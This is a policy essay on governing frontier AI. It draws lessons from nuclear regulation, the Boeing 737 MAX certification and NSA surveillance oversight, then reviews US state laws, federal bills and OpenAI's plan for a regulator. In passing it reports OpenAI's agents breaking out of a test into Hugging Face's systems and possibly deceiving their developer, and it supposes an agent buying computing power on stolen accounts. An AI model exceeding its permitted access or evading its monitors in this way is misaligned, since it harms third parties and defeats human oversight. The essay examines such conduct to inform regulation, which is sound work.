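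The 1957 reform is probably the most useful of these for AI, because a duty to publish the advisers' doubts made them harder to hide even while the AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. CAISI has no such duty. Splitting promotion from regulation would do less for AI than it did for nuclear power, since the AEC already had the experts and owned laboratories and other facilities worth $9.7 billion. Governments now depend on private developers for much of the expertise in AI, and a separate regulator would still have to get it from them.

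Licensing does not transfer easily to AI either. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and an inspector can work beside it. An AI developer could replace its best model several times in the 18 months that Trump's order treats as fast for licensing a reactor.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that each new aircraft design meets its safety rules. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some employees of the manufacturers approve work on its behalf. Under the Organization Designation Authorization scheme, the FAA authorised Boeing as a company, and Boeing chose and managed these employees. One of them might check a test result against the FAA's rules and approve it for the FAA, while Boeing paid her salary and set the deadline. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that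 supervised it had about 45.

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1960s design, so the FAA amended an existing certificate and concentrated on what had changed. One change was software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS repeatedly.

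The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the FAA itself did not. A year later, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid simulator training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed it.

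In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's engineers. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots and told them how to respond, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

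Boeing had followed the rules closely enough to get its airplane certified. The House report, as quoted by Good Morning America, took the two crashes of "a compliant airplane" as proof that the certification system was broken. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective overall and should be improved, not replaced. The safety record gave that view some support, since American airlines had gone a decade with almost no deaths while the FAA delegated most certification work. Delegation seems to work well for familiar parts that engineers at both the FAA and the manufacturer understand, but it worked badly for a new hazard that Boeing had a financial reason to play down.

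Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer picks as a delegate, and a manager who interferes with a delegate's work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA can't delegate the review of certain critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also strengthens protections for manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

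The act helped somewhat. In February 2024 an expert panel created under it reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit of delegates in a way that left less room for retaliation against them. But managers could still affect a delegate's pay and layoff ranking. The FAA can also take work back from Boeing. From 2019 it inspected every new MAX itself before delivery, and in September 2025 it returned part of that job to Boeing.

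Some proposals for AI would have private bodies certify developers, and the MAX shows the danger of letting a company pay and manage the people who check its work. But delegation in aviation rests on standards that AI lacks. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. An engineer can miscalculate this rate or hide the calculation, but another engineer can later find the error. There is no agreed figure for how often an AI model may help with a cyberattack or evade its monitors, so a delegate inside an AI company would have to decide what counts as safe as well as whether the model meets that standard.

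The MAX was an update of a decades-old design, and AI developers also often release a model as a modest update of the last one. A reviewer who looks only at the declared changes may miss an ability that the developer did not think worth declaring. Nobody could conceal the MAX crashes, but an AI company may be the only one that knows about a failure on its own computers.

### Telephone companies and a secret programme

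The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to bypass that court. With help from telephone companies, the agency collected some international calls and emails, along with records of who had called whom inside the country.

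Hardly anyone in a position to object to the surveillance programme knew about it. Members of Congress and their staff received 17 briefings before the New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005, according to a later count by the inspectors general of five agencies. Most of the briefings went to the leaders of the two intelligence committees, who could not discuss the programme with colleagues. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not evaluate what he had heard without advice from his staff. He could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter. At the special court, only the presiding judge knew. The government had informed her and her predecessor but had not asked for their approval.

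The Justice Department relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, for its first legal opinions on the programme. Its inspector general later called this "extraordinary and inappropriate". In March 2004 new leaders at the department concluded that part of the programme was unlawful and refused to certify it. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed course when they and the head of the FBI prepared to resign. This internal check took more than two years to work, and it depended on several senior officials being willing to lose their jobs.

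Companies could refuse government requests for customers' records, at some risk. Joseph Nacchio said through his lawyer that, as head of the telephone company Qwest, he had turned down such requests because the government had no court order. While defending himself against insider-trading charges, he also claimed that Qwest had lost government contracts after rejecting an earlier request. A jury convicted him, and nobody has established whether the claim was true.

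### Immunity for the companies

After the Times article, customers filed dozens of lawsuits against AT&T, Verizon and other companies. In July 2008 Congress passed a law that required judges to dismiss these suits if the attorney general certified that one of several conditions was met. One such condition was that the company had received a written assurance that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. Judges could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certification. A federal court dismissed the suits in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

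The Senate Intelligence Committee made a fair case for the companies. The companies had received letters stating that the president had authorised the work, and nearly all the letters added that the attorney general considered it lawful. A company can't easily check such a statement about a secret programme. If it risks ruin by trusting the government, it may refuse to help in a real emergency.

But the lawsuits were also one of the few ways to get a court to rule on the programme. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed letting the suits continue with the government replacing the companies as defendant. This would have protected the companies while still allowing courts to rule on whether the programme was legal. The Senate rejected the proposal, and it is hard to see a good reason why. Customers could still sue the government directly, but those cases mostly failed because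 the evidence was secret. The 2008 law did order the inspectors general's review, so the public got a report instead of the court ruling that the lawsuits might have produced.

### How the court and the committees performed

From 2006 the special court approved the bulk collection of domestic telephone records under a law that let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court interpreted "relevant" to cover records of nearly everyone's calls. It usually heard only from the government, and it did not write an opinion explaining its interpretation until August 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders.

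The judges did scrutinize the government's applications. The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially during its review. In 2009 he had rebuked the National Security Agency for checking new records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 telephone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the standard the court had set. But the court had no investigators of its own, and he learned of the practice from the Justice Department over two years after it began.

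The intelligence committees knew more than the court's critics, but could do little with that knowledge in public. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the agency collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so. Two years earlier, before a vote to extend the law, the administration had supplied a classified description of the programme for all House members to read. The leaders of the House Intelligence Committee did not tell the other members it was available, so some voted without knowing what the extension covered.

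In 2014 an independent federal privacy board concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorise the bulk collection. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection, told the court to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions as far as secrecy allowed.

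An AI developer that gets a confidential request from security officials is in much the same position as the telephone companies were. It may have to trust an official's word that the request is lawful, and the people affected do not know there is anything to challenge. The 2015 reforms would be worth copying for classified decisions about AI models, especially the opposing lawyer, who can see the evidence without making it public.

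A court of this kind would face two problems that the surveillance court did not. The telephone programme changed so little that judges could renew the same order about every 90 days and eventually notice violations. An AI model may have new abilities by the time an order comes up for renewal, so the judges would need technical staff who could test it. They would also need a law to apply. The surveillance court had a statute defining when the government could listen to a call, but no federal statute yet defines when the government may hold back an AI model.

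## State laws and proposals for a permanent US regulator

While Congress has been debating regulation, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers explain how they manage the worst risks. These laws rely mainly on disclosure. Several bills in Congress would go further and let a federal regulator block a model, which raises the question of who would control the regulator.

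### What three states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. These companies must publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

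Each company writes its own framework, so Northgate, the imaginary developer, can comply by promising very little and keeping its promise. If it makes strict promises and breaks one, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The penalty is also small, since a company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

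California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two laws but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The audit is important because an auditor can find broken promises that the company has not admitted.

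The laws resemble each other partly because a stricter bill failed in 2024. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The definition of an incident is a weak point in the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the definitions generally require actual harm, such as injury or property loss, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. When OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026, nobody was hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the deception, but it could have argued that the break-in itself did not count as an incident.

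California may soon require AI developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurts anyone. A state agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended this in autumn 2026, usually with a two-day deadline. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* also describes proposals for binding safety standards, state-licensed evaluators with full access to each large developer, and a power to order an immediate shutdown when danger is imminent and the company is not acting. The state could also cap the share of a company's computing power used for AI research done by AI.

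None of this is law yet. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plan but did not mention the cap when he listed the parts he liked. A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. It could take effect sooner if two-thirds of both houses vote to make it effective on signature, or if a simple majority passes it in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

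### Protection for employees who speak up

When only the company knows that a model is dangerous, its employees may be the only people who can tell a regulator. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. They may not protect an engineer who reports that a model has been hiding its actions from its monitors, because that may not be illegal.

SB 53 protects employees who report activities at their company that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell employees who use it each month what has been done about their report.

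But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Suppose a Northgate engineer who maintains the billing system notices that an AI agent has been buying computing power on stolen accounts. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which should protect her if she reports a likely crime but would help her less if she reported something dangerous but not illegal. A contractor who tests models may have the same problem.

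Connecticut has passed a narrower law focused on internal reporting and whistleblowers. In Congress, Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which went to a House committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, the committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote. The delay is odd, because whistleblower protection is among the easiest parts of AI law to write. Congress can model it on existing laws that protect employees who report financial fraud.

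### The attempt to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can pass a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called *pre-emption*.

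In June 2026 Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan published a compromise draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have created federal duties for developers and displaced state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that, as written, its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. In July the two legislators introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

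The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the pre-emption would start immediately and never expire, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up. In September ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to set a federal minimum and let states go beyond it. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that takes this approach.

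The case for one national rule is stronger than this retreat suggests. Northgate releases the same model in all 50 states, and making its lawyers work out whether a 72-hour or a 15-day deadline applies does not improve safety. A state can also impose costs on companies whose customers mostly live elsewhere. But the three main state laws are so similar that a company can meet all of them by following the strictest deadline and publishing one good framework. Conflicts between them are still mostly hypothetical, and Congress would leave a gap in oversight if it abolished them before a federal replacement was ready. It could avoid that by delaying pre-emption until a federal regulator has standards, staff and a working system for receiving reports.

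### Four bills, and who could stop a model

By early December 2026 Congress had three broad bills on frontier AI and a narrower one about emergency shutdowns. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three broad bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

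| Bill | Power over a model | Who examines it | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Independent verification organisations | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Original introduced in July, revision outlined in November |
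| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | No routine examination, but companies report incidents | In a House committee since July |

MONITOR and SAFE differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, Northgate would have to wait for approval before a release. Under SAFE, it would have to meet government standards and accept testing, but it could then go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary decided to stop the release. Requiring approval in advance is safer if the regulator is slow or short of staff, but it also gives more leverage to an official who wants a favour, because he can hold up a release by not acting on the application.

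The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three broad bills that would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before public release. This would largely solve the problem of regulators not knowing about in-house models. But evaluators who work beside Northgate's engineers every day would be at risk of capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant, partly for this reason, and an AI regulator could rotate its evaluators every year or two.

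SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors with almost no human help. No other federal bill had directly addressed such research. CAISI would need far more staff to use this power sensibly, because it would have to measure progress inside the company before deciding that it was too fast.

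The SAFE liability rule, also ambitious, would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face might have to prove that OpenAI was careless with its agents, which is hard for an outsider who has not seen the test set-up. The SAFE rule would put more of the cost on the company that chose to run the test. It could also make developers reluctant to run realistic tests, though that reluctance is probably appropriate when a company can't contain them.

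The bill's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties, emergency powers and due process as parts of the bill. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators would be in place around July 2028.

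The July version of FRONTIER took a lighter approach. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it covered companies that had trained models above the computing threshold in California's law and placed extra duties on those that spent the most on AI development. A sympathetic account from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) mentions a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. ARI complained that the bill let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. These descriptions are compatible if the government could intervene in an emergency but had no role in ordinary releases.

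Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the break-in. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents began inside a test and used a model the company had not released.

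That exclusion may be meant to avoid too many reports about models that misbehave in tests designed to make them misbehave. It would be better to exclude only misbehavior that stays inside the test. The penalties are much larger than California's, at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Northgate takes in about $55 million a day, so it would probably worry more about a court injunction than the fine.

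A fifth proposal, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would make the National Security Agency's voluntary review of new models compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. The review would cover more dangers than it does now, but the agency's conflict of interest would remain.

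None of these bills gives the job to a body with no other interest in the companies. The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, owns part of Intel and issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic. SAFE moves the final decision from the testing centre to the Commerce Secretary, which makes one person clearly responsible for it, but that person also has many other dealings with the company.

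A statute would at least improve a company's chances in court. The export-control law that the department used in June exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. Unless Congress excluded them too, a company could use that act to challenge a block under a new AI law, and a judge could review whether the department had followed the criteria and explained its decision. Congress could also help third parties such as Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, by stating clearly that they can sue.

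The bills will expire if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Lieu wants the kill-switch bill passed before January, perhaps because Trump is most likely to sign a bill with a Republican co-sponsor and one simple purpose.

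### OpenAI designs its own regulator

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on new models, OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It asks Congress to turn the common parts of the three state laws into a national law and then pre-empt state rules on the same risks. The plan would make CAISI a permanent institution with legal powers and better pay. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release.

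CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. A separate section would bar federal agencies from using models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

Much of this would burden OpenAI, which accepts yearly outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, enforceable penalties and continued liability for severe harm. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their responses, so the public would learn more about American models than it has since June. The ban on government use is also a sensible way to apply pressure, because the government would use its power as a customer through a rule that every supplier could read in advance.

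Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analyzed the plan line by line in a paper also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan argues that a test CAISI can't enforce is closer to advice than to a requirement. Disclosure and lawsuits might discipline a developer over ordinary faults, but they can't undo a catastrophe that the evaluator warned about.

The missed-deadline rule makes this worse. If CAISI can test two models a month and five developers each submit one on the same day, three of the five could reach the public untested through no fault of CAISI's. This could happen without coordination, since developers often release models within days of each other to avoid falling behind. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill has both, since it gives the government up to 60 days but lets a developer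 release the model if the review is still unfinished.

OpenAI has a fair reason to want a deadline, because without one an official could delay a model indefinitely and never have to justify a refusal. Three weeks later, the government did ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. A good rule would allow the regulator one short extension, with a written reason, and then require a decision.

Khan's most useful criticism is that Congress could pre-empt state laws well before a federal replacement was workable. Pre-emption takes one sentence and could start the next day, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or a model's progress towards improving itself, and few auditors are qualified to examine a frontier developer. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI says pre-emption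 should come with a comprehensive federal framework, so it is not asking for an immediate gap in regulation, but Congress could pass such a framework long before anyone could carry it out.

The plan also gives developers influence over CAISI's methods. CAISI would write the tests, but it would work with the companies and use measurements they supply. Some of this is unavoidable because the experts work at those companies. Khan recommends that CAISI keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders check them. CAISI would also need rules to keep staff out of decisions about their former employers and to limit how soon they could join a developer after leaving. OpenAI proposes temporary government jobs for AI researchers but does not mention such rules.

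Khan also questions why private assessors should do so much of the assessing. The government uses them to check cloud services because there are too many services for officials to examine. There are about five frontier developers, so the government could hire its own assessors, who would not depend on the companies for their next contract.

OpenAI's plan settles the parts that help the company, such as pre-emption and automatic release, but leaves Congress to work out the standard for liability. This is a stronger objection than the charge that OpenAI designed a regulator that could never stop it. That charge is true of the plan's central test, but the plan has some substance, and a company worried about political interference would have honest reasons to oppose a government veto.

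Anthropic has been less consistent. In June it proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse a release. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. On 30 November Amodei again called for the government to have the power to block models, and for independent evaluators with "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Legislators would do well to judge Anthropic by the bill text it supports, because it can call for stricter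 rules in a blog post without consequence.

### A new agency, or rules for the old ones

Martijn Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, a proper budget and safeguards against capture. The United States and allied countries could eventually recognize each other's security review decisions. The usual objection is that the industry or the president's allies would take over the agency. Rasser replies that the June order against Anthropic shows this risk is already greater without one.

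He is right that an agency should be compared with the present system, not an ideal one. But an agency can make capture both less likely and longer-lasting. Amazon's influence over one decision in June did not give it control of the next, whereas a company that shaped an agency's standard test would benefit at every release. The safeguards would therefore have to cover how the tests are written as well as individual decisions. Public methods, a ban on staff owning AI shares and a duty to disclose who supplied the evidence would be a reasonable start.

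The Atlantic Council proposes dividing the work among existing agencies. CAISI would evaluate models, the Commerce Department's export bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI, and the government's cyber-defence agency would supply information about threats. The criteria would be public even if the tests stayed secret. An emergency order would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Officials would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

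This design separates the officials who test a model from those who enforce the order, and CAISI's scientists would have to sign the evidence. However, companies may tell CAISI less if its findings can lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council responds that the rules for when a review starts should not depend on what a company volunteers.

### The June shutdown under those rules

The Atlantic Council considers how the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have worked under its own proposal. It concludes that the restriction might still have happened, but transparently and open to review. The details suggest that it probably would not have happened on the same day.

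Amazon's finding reached the White House on Thursday 11 June. To restrict the models on Friday, the Commerce Department would have needed CAISI to certify broad, ongoing harm. Officials had evidence of a way round Fable's safeguards, but no attack using it was publicly known. A CAISI scientist could honestly have written that the bypass was real and possibly serious, but not that harm was already under way. Amazon's report on Fable would not have been enough to restrict Mythos 5, which would have needed its own finding.

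If CAISI had found grounds for the order and the department had still issued it at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, four congressional committees would have had the evidence by Sunday afternoon. The committees could have asked which company had found the bypass, what else it stood to gain and whether other models had the same weakness. Anthropic could have appealed against a specific claim instead of negotiating over a verbal description.

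Under the time limit, the order would have expired on 12 July. The real order ended on 30 June, so the limit would not have brought the models back any sooner, but it might have changed the bargaining. Anthropic would have known the latest date it would get its product back, unless officials found new evidence, and it might have promised less about its future models in return.

The replay also shows two faults in the proposal. First, "ongoing harm" is too strict a test for an emergency, because a model that could soon help someone black out a city may not have harmed anyone yet. A better test would be whether serious harm is likely before the ordinary process can finish. Second, the rules cover formal orders but not informal requests. Officials who did not want to write a finding could ask Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and mention its export licences as an implied threat. Congress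 could require officials to record any request to delay or withdraw a model and send the record to the same committees within 48 hours.

### Private certifiers

Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, proposed a different system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers, who could choose whether to join. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that did its job badly.

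Competing certifiers could hire specialists at market salaries and update their standards faster than an agency can. No single official could block a model for political reasons, because its developer could switch certifiers, but developers could also switch to avoid strict standards. Boeing's delegates, the employees who certified its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, are a warning about lenient certification. The government could revoke a lenient certifier's licence only after noticing the problem.

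The lawsuit protection leaves other people to bear the losses from the certifier's mistakes. If Northgate's certifier overlooks a weakness and a customer uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital may be unable to recover its losses by suing anyone. OpenAI's plan is stricter on this point than Ball's because it rejects blanket protection, while SAFE extends developers' liability.

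MONITOR and FRONTIER also depend on outside verifiers, so Congress will have to decide who chooses and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Developers could pay into a common fund and the central body could assign the evaluators, so that an evaluator who failed Northgate would not lose Northgate's business.

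### Regulating companies instead of models

Most rules apply to models above some threshold, so they can miss a dangerous system built from several smaller models, or an old model made much more capable by giving it more time to work. A regulator could instead oversee any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development, and examine its security, internal controls and treatment of in-house models. FRONTIER's spending tiers already partly do this. The regulator would need to know about only a handful of companies, and it could inspect them before they had a finished model to test.

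Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative, has made the most far-reaching proposal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that every AI company would need a charter, as national banks do, and have to renew it every ten years. A new authority would charter smaller companies, but Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Companies would need board members representing workers and the public. They could own AI systems or AI infrastructure, but not both.

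Splitting infrastructure from AI systems would prevent some conflicts of interest like Amazon's in June. But making Congress vote on each large company is a bad idea. Every member would gain a vote to trade, and AI companies and their executives already spend heavily on elections. The proposal also does not define an AI company, which would matter a great deal to a bank or carmaker that trains its own models.

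### Free-speech objections to approving models

The First Amendment may limit a regulator that approves models in advance, since courts rarely allow prior restraints on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system because it lacked safeguards. The Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film must go to court quickly and prove the case, and that a judge must decide promptly.

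If releasing a model counts as speech, MONITOR's approval requirement could face a similar test. The government would reply that it is regulating what a model can do, not the content of its answers. That argument has some support in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at the program's function. A rule against releasing a model that can break into power companies' computer systems looks much like the ban in *Corley*, but a rule against releasing one that gives "biased" answers looks much more like film censorship.

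Congress could lower the risk by limiting the regulator to a list of dangerous abilities, forbidding it to consider a model's political opinions, and giving it a short deadline to approve the model or defend a refusal in court. OpenAI's plan avoids much of the problem because CAISI could not block anything, and Khan accepts that avoiding a government censor has real value. But even a system without approval can raise First Amendment problems if it makes companies publish reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to describe how they handled hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 is easier to defend because reports on whether a model can write attack programs are more factual and less political, though a company could still challenge it.

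### Whether Congress can protect a regulator from the president

Congress usually made American agencies independent by putting several commissioners in charge, giving them fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for serious failings. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935 but rejected it in *Trump v. Slaughter*. A new AI commission that wrote binding rules and blocked models would have similar powers, so the president could probably fire its members just as easily.

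Supporters of the ruling argue that an elected official should be able to remove commissioners because voters can't, and because a regulator that could stop the country's most valuable companies from releasing products would be very powerful. This argument is weaker when the president is also those companies' customer, promoter and possible shareholder. The president could immediately fire a commissioner who refused to clear a model that the Pentagon wanted.

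Congress can still set the regulator's duties, even if it can't protect the director from being fired. It can require public criteria, written reasons, publication of test results by a fixed date, and a list of officials who contacted the regulator about a model. A president could replace a director who obeyed these rules, but the replacement would have to obey them too. If she did not, a company or another affected party could sue in federal court, where judges have life tenure that *Slaughter* did not affect.

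Congress could also separate the power to publish test findings from the power to block a model's release. The Government Accountability Office belongs to Congress, and the president cannot fire its head. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so the office could not block a release. But it could hire engineers, test the models that CAISI has tested, and report to Congress when its findings differed from CAISI's. The law would have to require developers to give the office access, and its staff would need security clearances.

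The president could put pressure on private certifiers even though their employees do not work for him. The Supreme Court has allowed private bodies to help run federal programmes provided a government agency supervises them. The head of that agency would answer to the president and could threaten a certifier's licence.

State regulators are better protected, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's control of the federal executive. Trump cannot dismiss California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But California has its own conflict of interest. It relies heavily on income tax from a few very rich residents, many of whom own technology shares, so an order that shut down a leading model could cost the state a lot of money.
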